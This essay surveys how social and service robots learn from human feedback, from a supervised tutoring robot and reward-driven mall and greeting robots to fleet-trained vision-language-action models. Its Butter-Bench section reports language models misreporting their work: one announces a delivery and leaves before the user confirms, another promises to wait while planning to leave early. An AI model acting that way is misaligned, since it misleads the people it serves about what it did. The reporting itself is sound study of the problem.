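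None of this led to better test results. Children with the passive robot gained 12% of the knowledge they had been missing, those with the supervised robot 11%, and those with the autonomous robot 14%. The researchers found evidence that the robot's behaviour made no difference to these gains. They had set out to copy Bartlett's way of tutoring, not to find the best way, so the study can meet its aim even if the tutoring was not very effective. A school deciding whether to buy such a robot would probably care more about test results than about how closely the robot copied Bartlett.

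### Why the teacher's work did not shrink

The numbers of proposals Bartlett accepted, proposals she rejected and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant over the 25 sessions. But she said in her diary and a later interview that the work had become easier, and towards the end she was typing notes on a laptop while watching the tablet. She was the only teacher in the study, so her account contradicts the University of Plymouth press release, which quotes Tony Belpaeme, a co-author of the paper, as saying that teachers reported no reduction in their workload.

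The diary also helps explain why she kept rejecting proposals. In the third session, she cancelled every proposal to block the inappropriate ones. In the fourth, she found the robot "a bit overwhelming". By the thirteenth, she had noticed that it often made good suggestions and that she was skipping them automatically. Even after it became easy to control, she wrote, "I still tend not to let it carry out its suggested actions". The researchers attribute this to the robot making proposals too often, which sometimes left her no time to consider them.

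This probably affected what the program learned as well as the workload. When Bartlett cancelled a good proposal out of habit, the program stored it with a reward of −1, as if it were a bad one. A teacher who looked away to deal with another pupil could make the opposite mistake and approve a bad proposal, because the system treats silence as consent. Bartlett had only one child to watch, so a schoolteacher running a class might make both mistakes more often.

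### How much of this was social learning

The robot acquired a small social skill, since it could praise or encourage a child at about the moment Bartlett would have. This is more than knowing norms, because the robot did it live with children who played in unexpected ways, some hectically and others waiting on purpose. It also learned the skill from Bartlett's examples, whereas researchers programmed the smile timing of the robot toddler Diego-san.

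Engineers had done a good deal of the work before Bartlett began supervising the robot. Senft and colleagues describe its controller as initially a blank slate, and it did start without any examples. But it already had a list of possible actions, none of them rude, and numbers recording how long ago things had happened, which it needed to learn when to congratulate anyone. The robot's good behaviour from the first minute depended on both this list and Bartlett's supervision.

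The study gives no evidence that the robot developed a general disposition to be encouraging. The researchers tested it only in the game it had trained on, where it never had to give anything up to encourage a child. Testing for a disposition would require a different game, or a child who was upset about something else. The inputs the researchers describe cover only the game and recent touches and actions, so with those alone the robot could not tell that a child was crying and would keep giving hints about the game.

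It is also unclear whether the robot needed to learn from a person. The researchers concede that a policy written by hand, or even a random one, might have done just as well with the children, because they compared the learned policy only with a robot that offered no help. A simple rule that congratulated the child two seconds after each success would have been a useful comparison. They also did not compare the robot with an on-screen character. The learning program worked from the state of the game and Bartlett's choices, and could have run much the same without a body. Children may well respond differently to a physical robot, but that is separate from what the robot learns.

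### Later robots with human teachers

A follow-up project partly supplied the missing comparison. Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan (2021), in *LEADOR*, describe a robot fitness coach that learned from a professional instructor in much the same way. The instructor also helped to design the coach beforehand and evaluate it afterwards. They report that live teaching compared favourably with the next-best alternative, a set of rules designed with the expert. The case for live teaching came partly from Winkle's earlier research with therapists, who responded to each client so intuitively that it was hard to extract clear rules. A schoolteacher's sense of when to step in may be just as hard to turn into rules. However, the comparison involved a fitness coach, so it does not settle whether live teaching works better for classroom robots.

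*LEADOR* also proposes that the expert should be able to resume teaching whenever circumstances change. The robot in the Plymouth study stopped learning once it was on its own, so it could not have adjusted to a new class.

More recent educational robots often put the human in a different role. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), children teach a robot that acts as a fellow pupil. The robot gives answers, the child marks them right or wrong, and the robot updates its policy by reinforcement learning. The aim is for the child to learn by teaching. Trial and error is much less of a problem here, because the robot's wrong answers give the child something to correct. The robot mainly learns the subject matter, so this work extends SPARC's idea of live feedback but adds little to its social side.

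Other researchers have connected classroom robots to language models, which give them a great deal of conversational ability before any lesson begins. Sievers (2025), in *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom*, used a Pepper robot with ChatGPT to teach new material to groups of high school students. All the students thought its presentation was at least partially appropriate. The study tested whether students would accept such a robot, so it provides little evidence about whether the robot could improve under a teacher's guidance.

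*Teachy Mini* (2026) more directly addresses how to make a robot tutor behave well. Its developers gave a small robot written instructions on good tutoring and let it look things up in the course material. In a trial with 24 participants in higher education, it asked guiding questions and offered emotional support more consistently than a control robot, and participants rated its behaviour as more responsible. The instructions and course material produced these improvements without a person correcting the robot after each session. Writing instructions is a quicker way to get an encouraging tutor than three hours of supervised practice, and it suits anyone who can say what they want. It is less suited to the timing that Bartlett taught, which she might have found hard to put into words.

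The two approaches could be combined, since SPARC does not depend on any particular learning algorithm. A language model could propose what the robot should say, and a teacher could confirm, replace or cancel it. But she would have to read each new sentence before the robot spoke, while the child waited. Bartlett only had to recognise a few familiar types of action, and she still found the proposals came too fast.

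## Learning from people's reactions, and how the lessons go wrong

Madeleine Bartlett spent a little over three hours approving and cancelling the Plymouth robot's proposals, and few schools could spare someone to do that for long. A robot that could learn from people's ordinary reactions would not need such a supervisor. People smile, frown, answer, walk off or take an outstretched hand, and a program can turn any of these into a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) counts this as an advantage, because people give such signals anyway and collecting them takes no extra effort.

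### How a reaction changes a policy

To choose between actions, the robot needs an estimate of the reward each one will bring. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot expects if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can afterwards, with γ again making later rewards count for less. After every action, the program corrects its estimate:

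Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the new situation, and maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action available there. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017), in *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to teach a Pepper robot to greet people in places such as a cafeteria, a department reception and common rooms. The robot could wait, look towards someone, wave, or offer its hand. A touch sensor hidden under a woollen glove detected whether anyone took the hand. Offering its hand earned the robot a reward of 1 if someone took it and −0.1 if nobody did. The other three actions always earned 0. The discount factor, γ, was 0.99.

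Suppose a visitor is taking the robot's photograph. In this example the estimates and α are invented, but the rewards and γ are the real ones. The program values offering a hand at 0.30 and looking at the visitor at 0.25, so the robot offers its hand. The visitor goes on taking pictures, and the best action in the new situation is worth 0.20. With α at 0.5, the estimate for offering a hand becomes

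0.30 + 0.5 × (−0.1 + 0.99 × 0.20 − 0.30) ≈ 0.20.

Looking now has the higher value, so the next time someone holds up a camera, the robot will look at them and keep its hand down.

The robot can learn to wave with the same formula, although waving itself never earns a reward. If a wave makes a passer-by stop in front of the robot, where offering a hand is worth 0.80, the estimated value of waving rises from 0.20 to about 0.50.

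No program could store a separate estimate for every possible camera image, so Qureshi and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the values from the last eight frames of an ordinary camera and a depth camera. The robot met people for about four hours a day. The network trained while the robot rested, because stopping to compute in the middle of a greeting would seem rude.

After the robot had performed 13,938 actions over 14 days, the researchers tested the network on recorded scenes it had not seen before. Three volunteers reviewed the action the network chose for each scene and, by majority vote, judged 95.3% of the choices correct. The network offered a hand to someone standing directly in front of the robot, and waited when a person was working on a laptop or carrying things. With only the ordinary camera, its accuracy was 85.9%, and with only the depth camera, 82.6%.

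The volunteers judged recordings, so the figure reflects knowledge of norms more than social skill in a live encounter. The robot that people met in the cafeteria was also much less polished. It chose all its actions at random at first, and was meant to reduce the random share to 10% over 28,000 actions. It completed only about half that number, so on this schedule more than half its actions would still have been random on the last day. Random actions matter little when the worst mistake is an unwanted handshake, but they show why Senft and colleagues were reluctant to use trial and error with children.

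The researchers also trained networks with other penalties for a failed handshake. With no penalty, the robot always tried to shake hands, and with a penalty of 1 it was reluctant to try at all. This is because offering a hand has an expected immediate reward of p − c(1 − p), where p is the chance that someone takes it and c is the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, the reward is positive whenever p is above about 0.09, but with a penalty of 1 it is positive only when p is above 0.5. The network trained with the 0.1 penalty best matched the volunteers' judgements. The robot learned from people's reactions when a handshake was likely, but the researchers decided how forward it should be by setting the penalty.

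### Tega, a reading companion

In *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) used children's facial expressions as part of the reward that trained their robot, Tega. EU law now restricts this practice in schools. Tega spoke in a childlike voice and behaved like a fellow pupil. It told stories to children aged four to six in three public schools in the Boston area, asked questions during each story, and then invited each child to retell it. The 67 children were bilingual or still learning English.

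The program kept a table of 120 estimates for each child, one for each combination of 20 situations and six kinds of sentence. A situation combined how the child had answered a question with how animated the child's face was, relative to that child's usual range. The kinds of sentence differed in how hard the grammar was and whether they contained a word new to the child. Half the reward came from the child's engagement, and half from the phrases the child reused when retelling the story. The program used the estimates to choose the next book from a library of 81.

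Tega adapted the books in this way for 22 children. Another 22 heard stories from a Tega that followed a fixed curriculum, and 23 had no robot. The researchers added 25 unfamiliar words to some of the stories, such as "donned" for "put on", and tested all the children on them before and after. All three groups began with error rates between 74% and 79%. After three months the rate was 75% without a robot, 61% with the fixed curriculum and 51% with the adapted books.

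It is less clear how much Tega had learned about each child. Park and colleagues compared different children's tables and found that the best kind of sentence for a given situation matched only 21% of the time on average, which they take as strong evidence that the robot had adapted to individuals. But two tables filled in at random would match about 17% of the time, or more often if they contained ties. The program had tried each combination fewer than four times on average, and its estimates had not settled. The word test is better evidence that adapting the books helped, though with only about twenty children in each robot group, the true difference between adapted and fixed books could be much smaller than the measured one.

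Tega used children's reactions to choose stories, not to learn manners. It greeted children, called them by name and expressed itself in the same way in both robot groups.

### The same encounters scored in two ways

A designer who wants a robot to learn manners has to decide which reaction counts as success. Suppose a robot at a school reception desk tries short answers on ten visitors and long answers on another ten, with these invented results.

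| Answers | Visitors who said thank you | Visitors who asked something else |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Long | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

If the robot gets a reward of 1 when a visitor thanks it, short answers earn 0.8 on average and long ones 0.4, so it learns to be brief. If it gets the same reward when a visitor asks another question, short answers earn 0.3 and long ones 0.8, so it learns to talk at length. In the second case, the robot may have learned to be confusing, since visitors who couldn't pick out the room number from a long answer would have to ask again.

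Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, ran a comparison of this kind in a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days, a 28-centimetre humanoid robot called Sota stood beside the floor map, gave directions and chatted with visitors. A language model supplied its words. The robot learned only how fast to speak and whether to be concise or detailed, choosing from six combinations of the two.

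The researchers had the robot learn from scratch under three different rewards. The first counted an encounter as a success if the visitor rated it 6 or 7 out of 7 on a tablet, the second if the conversation closed with a farewell or thanks, and the third if the visitor and robot completed at least two exchanges. Three of the researchers, rather than the robot, judged the second and third by watching the camera footage live and pressing a button for success or failure, and the majority decided.

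The program used Thompson sampling, which is simpler than Q-learning because it treats each encounter as a single choice and ignores what might follow from it. The program counts the successes and failures of each way of speaking and uses them to estimate a range of plausible success rates. Before an encounter, it draws one rate at random from each range and uses the way of speaking with the highest rate drawn. A way of speaking with few trials has a wide range, so its rate is sometimes high enough for the program to try it again, while one that has often failed is seldom chosen.

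Each entry below gives the share of successes and the number of encounters in which the robot spoke that way.

| Way of speaking | High rating | Thanks or farewell | Two exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 41% of 44 | 33% of 96 | 60% of 198 |
| Slow, detailed | 49% of 39 | 0% of 9 | 25% of 8 |
| Normal, concise | 63% of 98 | 39% of 148 | 56% of 99 |
| Normal, detailed | 61% of 240 | 36% of 105 | 50% of 18 |
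| Fast, concise | 38% of 16 | 39% of 114 | 44% of 27 |
| Fast, detailed | 56% of 43 | 0% of 8 | 60% of 117 |

When the robot was rewarded with visitors' ratings, it learned to speak mostly at normal speed. When it was rewarded for two exchanges with a visitor, it usually spoke either slowly and concisely or quickly and in detail. Song and colleagues suggest that slow speech made the robot seem approachable, while fast, detailed speech was entertaining and gave people more to ask about. These explanations are guesses, but the robot clearly learned different habits under the two rewards, with the same hardware in the same mall.

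It is doubtful whether the habits were good. Song and colleagues also ran the robot with its way of speaking chosen at random, and put the results in an appendix. From their counts, the learning robot earned a high rating in 57% of encounters and the random one in 58%. The figures were 36% and 37% for a thank you or farewell, and 57% and 58% for two exchanges. They consider the comparison unfair because they collected most of the random data on holidays and most of the rest on weekdays. The comparison gives no sign that learning helped, though it doesn't show that learning was useless.

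The results for thanks and farewells also show how a robot can give up on a speaking style too soon. Slow, detailed speech and fast, detailed speech each failed in all of their first five trials, and the robot then tried them only four and three more times, respectively. Song and colleagues attribute the failures to detailed answers prolonging the conversation, but detailed answers at normal speed succeeded 36% of the time. In the mostly holiday data, the slow and fast versions succeeded 29% and 47% of the time.

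### Whether a body draws a different reaction

A chatbot can also learn from ratings and the length of conversations, so these methods give a robot an advantage only if people react to it differently. In *The benefit of being physically present*, Li (2015) surveyed 33 experiments and found that people responded more favourably to a robot in the room than to the same robot on a screen, and were more persuaded by it. People responded alike to a robot and an animated character when both appeared on a screen. Li concluded that physical presence matters, but that having a physical body does not matter much in itself.

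*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (2011) describes an experiment in which people moved books with the help of a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on live video. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it either way, but they were more likely to carry out an unusual request and gave it more personal space when it was physically present. A robot could therefore learn something about personal space from people in a corridor that it would not learn over video.

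A later review, *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), is more cautious. It points out that most social robots do not handle objects to achieve their goals, so their advantage over a cheaper virtual character is less obvious.

These studies measured how people behaved, not whether a robot learned more as a result. Stronger reactions help a robot learn only if people react differently to its good and bad behaviour. A more persuasive robot might even learn worse lessons, because people who go along with its odd requests reward it for making them.

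### Reactions that are hard to read

In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and left it to serve whoever came. Some of its mistakes were deliberate, such as forgetting the cup, and others were unplanned. The researchers found 43 errors in 39 encounters with 49 people. People reacted visibly or audibly to 42 of the errors.

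However, people also reacted when nothing had gone wrong. They smiled at 60% of the errors, but they also smiled at error-free moments in 62% of encounters, and they laughed about equally often in both cases. A robot that took smiles as praise would have learned almost nothing from them. Grimacing and helping were clearer signs of an error. People grimaced at 21% of errors and stepped in to help after 44%, and they did neither at other times. Even helping caused problems, because some people did the wrong thing and the robot could not tell that anyone had intervened.

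Reactions also came late. People took 19 seconds on average to react to an error, with wide variation. In one encounter the arm dropped a coffee capsule, went through the motions of loading it, closed the machine and brewed plain hot water. If a customer grimaces only when the cup arrives, the program will first lower its estimate for delivering cups. Q-learning can eventually lower the estimate for the step where the capsule was dropped, since each estimate depends on the one after it, but this takes many similar failures.

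Groups spoke about 69 sentences per encounter, compared with about three from a lone customer. They made useful comments on 96% of errors, compared with 15% for lone customers, but also talked far more about unrelated things. One person explained that the arm "didn't press hard enough so it didn't puncture the pod". The robot's language-model component could receive what people said, but the researchers left it switched off for this trial.

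People also behaved differently as they became familiar with the robot. Many who came back stopped filming it, and some looked at their phones or walked away while it worked. Some who had seen it fail before were pleased when it merely did its job. Akalin and Loutfi report a similar problem when people train robots deliberately. The trainers give less feedback over time and reward more than they punish. If a robot simply added up its rewards, its performance could appear to be getting worse when its teacher was only getting bored.

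Stiber and colleagues recommend interpreting reactions in context. For example, the robot might check where a person is looking, or give more weight to a reaction that several people share. They cite laboratory studies in which context improved error detection, but they did not test this approach in the hallway. Song and colleagues corrected ratings more simply. Because earlier studies had shown that visitors tend to rate generously, they counted a 5 out of 7 as a failure.

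Robots can also learn from people's brain signals instead of their facial expressions. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used electrical signals that the brain produces when a person notices an error. A program estimated the probability that a person had noticed an error, and the robot's reward included 1 minus that probability. The program classified the signals correctly 70 to 90% of the time for most people. A simulated robot arm trained with this feedback, along with ordinary rewards for success and penalties for collisions, moved an object past obstacles in 39% of late trials. It never succeeded in those trials without the brain signals, and succeeded 54% of the time with a detailed reward that engineers had written by hand.

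This suggests a robot can learn from a reward that is often wrong, as long as it is right more than half the time. But the brain signals came from recordings of twelve people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm. Using the method in a school would also mean asking pupils and teachers to wear electrode caps.

### Pleasing people is not the same as serving them

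A robot that read every reaction correctly could still learn the wrong thing. Pupils may frown at hard questions and smile at jokes, so a robot rewarded for smiles would ask fewer hard questions. Sota's main job in the mall was to give directions, but none of its three rewards depended on whether the visitor found the shop.

Tega's mixed reward was meant to deal with this. The program averaged a score for engagement and a score for learning, each ranging from −100 to 100. A child who answers a question with a very animated face but repeats none of the story's phrases afterwards scores 100 for engagement and −100 for learning, so the robot's reward is 0. A child who answers with little expression but reuses a sentence that has a new word and difficult grammar scores 25 for engagement and 100 for learning, so the reward is 62.5. A robot rewarded only for engagement would have favoured the stories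 that produced the first child's reaction.

The word test suggests that the children learned from the stories Tega chose. However, Park and colleagues did not test a version that rewarded engagement alone, so it is unclear how much difference the learning half of the reward made. Rewarding a robot for achieving its purpose also requires a program that can measure whether it has done so. A program can count new words in a retelling fairly easily, but it would struggle to tell whether a robot had helped a shy pupil make friends.

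Song and colleagues suggest rewarding results that take longer to appear, such as whether people come back or complete a task over several visits. These rewards would better reflect whether the robot serves people, though people also come back to things that only entertain them. Learning would also be slower, because the robot might wait a week for a reward and then have to work out which of its many actions led to it. In Plymouth, Bartlett could withhold approval from an action that would have pleased the child. A designer who replaces her with the child's own reactions loses that check.

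### People who teach badly on purpose

*Why do children abuse robots?* (Kanda, Nomura and colleagues, 2016) describes children who swore at a robot in a shopping mall, repeatedly blocked its path, and sometimes kicked and punched it. Adults mistreat robots too. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes hitchBOT, a Canadian robot that hitchhiked thousands of miles before someone, apparently an adult, vandalised it.

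None of these robots learned to misbehave, but it is easy to see how one could. If a robot is rewarded whenever a conversation reaches two exchanges, five minutes of shouting from a child who blocks its way would count as a successful conversation. The robot would then become more likely to repeat whatever set the child off.

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversation, on Twitter. Users set out to make it post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned. But users tried to corrupt it for fun, and some pupils would probably try the same with a robot in their school.

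One remedy is to keep the robot away from such people. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) had the robot predict when abuse was likely and move away before it began. They report that this reduced abuse in the mall. Moving away protects the robot's hardware and, if the robot is learning, keeps it from learning some bad lessons. In a school, however, a robot that avoids groups of boisterous children could end up learning mainly from the quiet ones.

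Another safeguard is to limit what anyone can teach the robot. Song and colleagues tried out all six ways of speaking beforehand and agreed that they were natural and safe, so the worst a prankster could do was make Sota speak in an unhelpful style. That would have been fairly easy. Fast, concise speech had earned 6 high ratings in 16 encounters. If thirty of a prankster's friends had given it top marks, it would have had 36 out of 46, or 78%, well ahead of the 63% for the best alternative. The limit also restricts what a kind and patient teacher can teach. None of the mall's visitors could have taught Sota to lower its voice, because volume was not among its options.

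### Copying a lesson to a whole fleet

A child who picks up a bad habit at school may pass it on to a few friends, but a company can copy a robot's habits to every robot of the same model overnight, because they are numbers in a file. Everything Sota learned under one reward, for example, fits into twelve numbers, which count the successes and failures for each way of speaking.

Companies have a good reason to share lessons between robots. Tega kept a separate table for each child, so a mistake with one child could not affect another, but this left the program with fewer than four trials of each combination. Fifty robots that pooled their experience would have had plenty of trials.

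A lesson that suits the place where a robot learned it may be wrong elsewhere. Sota's results suggest that this could happen even within one building. Visitors gave fast, concise speech a high rating in 38% of encounters when most of the data came from weekdays, and in 74% when most came from holidays. Chance may account for some of the gap, since the lower figure is based on only 16 encounters. Still, a company would be taking a considerable risk if it copied the weekday habits to robots in other malls, or in hospitals where many patients are hard of hearing. It would also spread any habits that pranksters had taught the robot.

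None of these robots shared its lessons with others, so these studies don't show how often sharing goes wrong or which safeguards work best. A sensible company would at least test new habits before copying them, try them on a few robots first and keep the old version in case it had to go back. Qureshi and colleagues' procedure would make the testing fairly easy, because their network changed only between sessions and they had a set of recorded scenes for volunteers to judge. But if none of those scenes showed a person who disliked being touched, the network could pass the test and every robot in the fleet would go on offering such people its hand.

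## What robots learn in offices, warehouses and factories

Companies have trained fleets of robots at work for several years, but mostly to handle objects. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, in which 23 of Google's robots learned to sort rubbish in three office buildings. A robot earned a reward of 1 for moving a misplaced item to the right bin, and nothing otherwise. A robot starting from scratch would almost never have earned the reward, so engineers wrote a simple program that picked up any object, which succeeded about 20% of the time, and added practice in simulation. They also set up "robot classrooms", where 20 robots practised continuously at waste stations.

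The training data grew to 9,527 hours of robot experience, and over two years the robots made 3,803 visits to the office stations. The best version sorted 84.35% of misplaced objects in difficult test scenes. At stations that staff had filled during an ordinary day, the robots reduced the waste in the wrong bins by up to 53%.

Staff affected the reward only through what they threw away. A robot that kept someone waiting at the bins received the same reward as one that moved aside, so the training did not encourage robots to move aside.

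*AutoRT* (2024), from Google DeepMind, describes a fleet with more varied work. One model interpreted each robot's camera images, and a language model proposed tasks. More than 20 robots in several buildings recorded 77,000 attempts, some of them under human remote control. The aim was to collect varied training data, so the total doesn't measure how well the robots performed. The developers also report that the robots could align with human preferences, and they credit this to the language models, which had learned from text before any robot entered the buildings.

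### From demonstrations to practice

Most newer systems are vision-language-action models. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy of such a robot as

π(Aₜ | oₜ), where Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁].

Here oₜ is the robot's input at time t, which consists of its camera images, an instruction in words and the positions of its joints. Aₜ is a chunk of the next H movements. The model outputs several movements at once partly because small errors then build up less, and partly because large models run only a few times a second, while an arm needs dozens of commands a second.

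Developers first train such a model on demonstrations, in which people steer robots by remote control. RT-2, the first model of this kind, represented movements as text so that a language model could produce them as it produces words. Many later models have a separate part that starts with random numbers and refines them over several steps into a smooth movement.

Unlike the corridor robot's policy, most vision-language-action models use only current observations, because long histories are slow to process and a model trained on them can learn to rely on coincidental patterns. A robot running such a model would struggle to tell whether a conversation was beginning or ending. Some newer designs have a memory, such as MemER, which stores selected images and can handle tasks that require several minutes of recall. That would be enough to follow a short conversation, but not to remember what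 annoyed a teacher the day before.

A robot that only imitates its demonstrators can at best match them. To do better it has to practise, and *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the paper, first trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and kinds of robot. It then trained the model on demonstrations of a single job, such as making espresso, and let the robot attempt it. People marked each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert watched and took over the controls when the robot made a mistake.

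The robot loses 1 for every step it takes, and a large amount at the end if it fails. A second network, the value function V, learns from all the attempts to predict the total still to come. For an attempt that is going well, this is minus the number of steps left. The program uses V to judge whether a stretch of N steps went better or worse than expected:

advantage = (rewards during the N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

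Suppose the robot is carrying a cup to a counter where a customer is leaning, and V is −300 (all figures here are invented). If the robot reaches past her, V rises to −230 after 50 steps, and the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20. If it spends those 50 steps waiting for her to move, V stays at −300, and the advantage is −50 − 300 + 300 = −50.

The program labels actions above some threshold "positive" and the rest "negative". If the threshold is 0, reaching past the customer is positive and waiting is negative. The developers retrain the model on both kinds of action, adding the label to its input as text. When the robot works, they always give it the label "positive", so it will tend to reach past customers. It would learn to wait only where bumping into people often spoiled the coffee.

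The people involved could use this method to teach the robot some manners. The program labels every human correction positive, so the robot would learn from an expert who took over and made it wait. Raters could also fail any attempt in which it jostled someone. But Amin and colleagues used the method to make the robot reliable and fast. An espresso counted as a success if the robot finished within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as spilling the coffee.

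After practice, the robot made more than twice as many espressos an hour as the version trained on demonstrations of the job, and failed about half as often. It also learned to assemble cardboard boxes for a factory. After two rounds of practice, each with 600 attempts on its own and 360 with an expert ready to step in, it folded and labelled the boxes in time in about 90% of attempts. In another test, it learned without any corrections to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and succeeded 97% of the time.

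Corrections were less useful than one might expect. Amin and colleagues point out that a person who takes over disrupts the robot's work and that even experts correct it inconsistently, so corrections mainly fix large mistakes. As a remedy, *BEE* (2026) proposes a program that predicts how a person would correct each movement and how much such corrections vary in each direction. The program then pulls the robot towards the predicted correction, with a strength proportional to 1 divided by the variance. If people always lift a cup to nearly the same height, with a variance of 1, but approach it from different sides, with a variance of 25, the pull towards their height is 25 times as strong as the pull towards their approach, which leaves the robot free to find its own approach.

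This is a sensible way to work out what a teacher cares about. In principle it would also apply to manners, if staff consistently steered a robot away from a doorway but disagreed about how fast it should go. *BEE* uses it for movements where success depends on a few millimetres.

### Fleets with less human teaching

Fleets can practise much faster. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked groceries, made tea, juice and cocktails, and packed shoes. A model trained only on demonstrations scored 0.76 on average. Reinforcement learning on stored recordings, which included failed attempts, raised this to 0.88, and about 60 robot-hours of new practice raised it to 0.95. More than half the gain came before the new practice began. The longer tasks gave half marks for a step done imperfectly or on a second try, so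 the final score is not quite a success rate.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) further reduces the teacher's role. People first demonstrate the task and correct the robots. After that, they only mark each attempt as a success or failure and tidy up for the next one. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the attempt ended. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for moments when the scene and the robot's posture were similar, and trains more heavily on what the robots did in those moments. With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The final policies for five tasks succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2% of trials on two robots that had not collected any of the data.

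The method suits immediately obvious failures, such as a dropped phone, but it would work much less well for social mistakes. The hallway coffee robot's customers took 19 seconds on average to react, so if a complaint marked the end of an attempt, the mistake would usually fall outside the three seconds before it.

These fleets also show that a robot can become very good at a job without becoming more sociable. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, propose a five-level scale for robots on which social ability rises with autonomy and the difficulty of the work, from no social cognition, through simple interaction and emotional intelligence, to "advanced social intelligence". A robot that packages phones almost perfectly but takes no notice of anyone is hard to place on this scale.

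Several companies have put humanoid robots to work in factories and warehouses, where they mostly move parts and containers. A human shape helps a robot use spaces and tools made for people, but it doesn't change what the robot is rewarded for. The training data may matter more. Kadam and Parsa report that NVIDIA trained a recent version of GR00T, its openly available model for humanoids, partly on 20,000 hours of video filmed from people's point of view. Such video could include people handing things over or stepping aside. NVIDIA reports that the new version follows instructions better, which is different from learning these social behaviors. Outsiders can't check the new version's results as thoroughly as the first version's because NVIDIA published only release notes for it.

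### Passing people, handing things over and asking for help

Some robots train for encounters with people, and moving through a crowd is the most developed case. Kadam and Parsa describe AsyncVLA, which runs a large model on a remote computer and a small one on the robot. The small model adjusts the route using what the robot currently sees, even when the large model's instructions are up to six seconds old. The robot reached its goal among pedestrians without a collision in 85% of trials, which its developers report as 40% above the strongest alternative.

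This is a useful skill, but the score treats people as moving obstacles. A robot would fail if it stopped politely and never reached its destination, but it would pass if it got there by making a nurse flatten herself against the wall. A better score would compare the path people took with the path they would have taken without the robot.

Handing someone an object, such as a cup, takes more coordination, because the robot has to let go when the other person has a firm grip. Engineers could train this like most other handling tasks and count it as a success if the person ends up holding the cup. The robot would then learn when to open its gripper, which also matters for safety, but not how to tell whether the person has a free hand or wants the cup yet. Physical Intelligence's espresso task ends with serving the drink, and its published success criterion does not mention a customer.

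In the practice methods of Wang and colleagues and Amin and colleagues, a human operator decides when the robot needs help. To ask for help, the robot would have to notice the need itself. The value function could make this possible, since its estimate drops when an attempt starts to go wrong. But if the reward counted only steps and failures, the robot would ask inconsiderately. If a failure is penalized as much as 1,000 steps, and asking a colleague takes 100 steps and always works, the robot should ask whenever its chance of failure is above 10%, however busy the colleague is. To make it more considerate, a designer would have to add a penalty for interrupting that depends on what the colleague is doing.

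### A language model in charge of an office robot

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) more directly tested waiting and asking. The researchers, at Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray. The models chose from simple commands such as driving, taking a photograph, waiting and sending someone a message. The job was to deliver butter, and the researchers tested five parts of it separately and also the whole job. Each of six models tried each task five times. Three people who did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand did the same job by remote control, using the same commands.

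| Task | Average of six models | Best model on the task | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms they have taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
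| Do the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, while the people averaged 95%. The models did worst on the two tasks that most depended on another person. When the user was not at the place marked on the map, no model asked where they had gone. In one of the waiting trials, Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and began docking at its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have answered.

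In one successful run, Claude Opus 4.1 promised to leave once the user had taken the butter, but in its reasoning it planned to "wait a brief moment and then head to the dock". It knew the social norm well enough to make the promise. Whether it kept the promise depended on how quickly the user took the butter.

The samples were small. A score of 20% means one success in five attempts, and the human score of 67% probably means that one of the three operators also left too soon. All six models date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the scores are poor evidence of how a current model would perform.

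The test also shows little about what robots could learn in an office. The researchers cleared the model's working record between tasks, so it could not learn from a user who complained that the robot had left with the butter. They did test Gemini ER 1.5, which its developers had trained further to reason about the physical world. It averaged 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, and passed neither of the two social tasks. This suggests that such training covers little about people, but Gemini ER 1.5 may also be built on a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It responds about as fast as a smaller Gemini model, and its developers do not say which one they built it on.

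### How much experience manners would take

Robots have far less data to learn from than language models do. The largest definite figure Kadam and Parsa give for a model's robot data is about 20,000 hours. One robot working 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to collect that much. A person reading for 20,000 hours at 250 words a minute would read 300 million words, while large language models train on trillions. The comparison is rough, since an hour of video contains more raw data than an hour of reading, but the gap is still very large.

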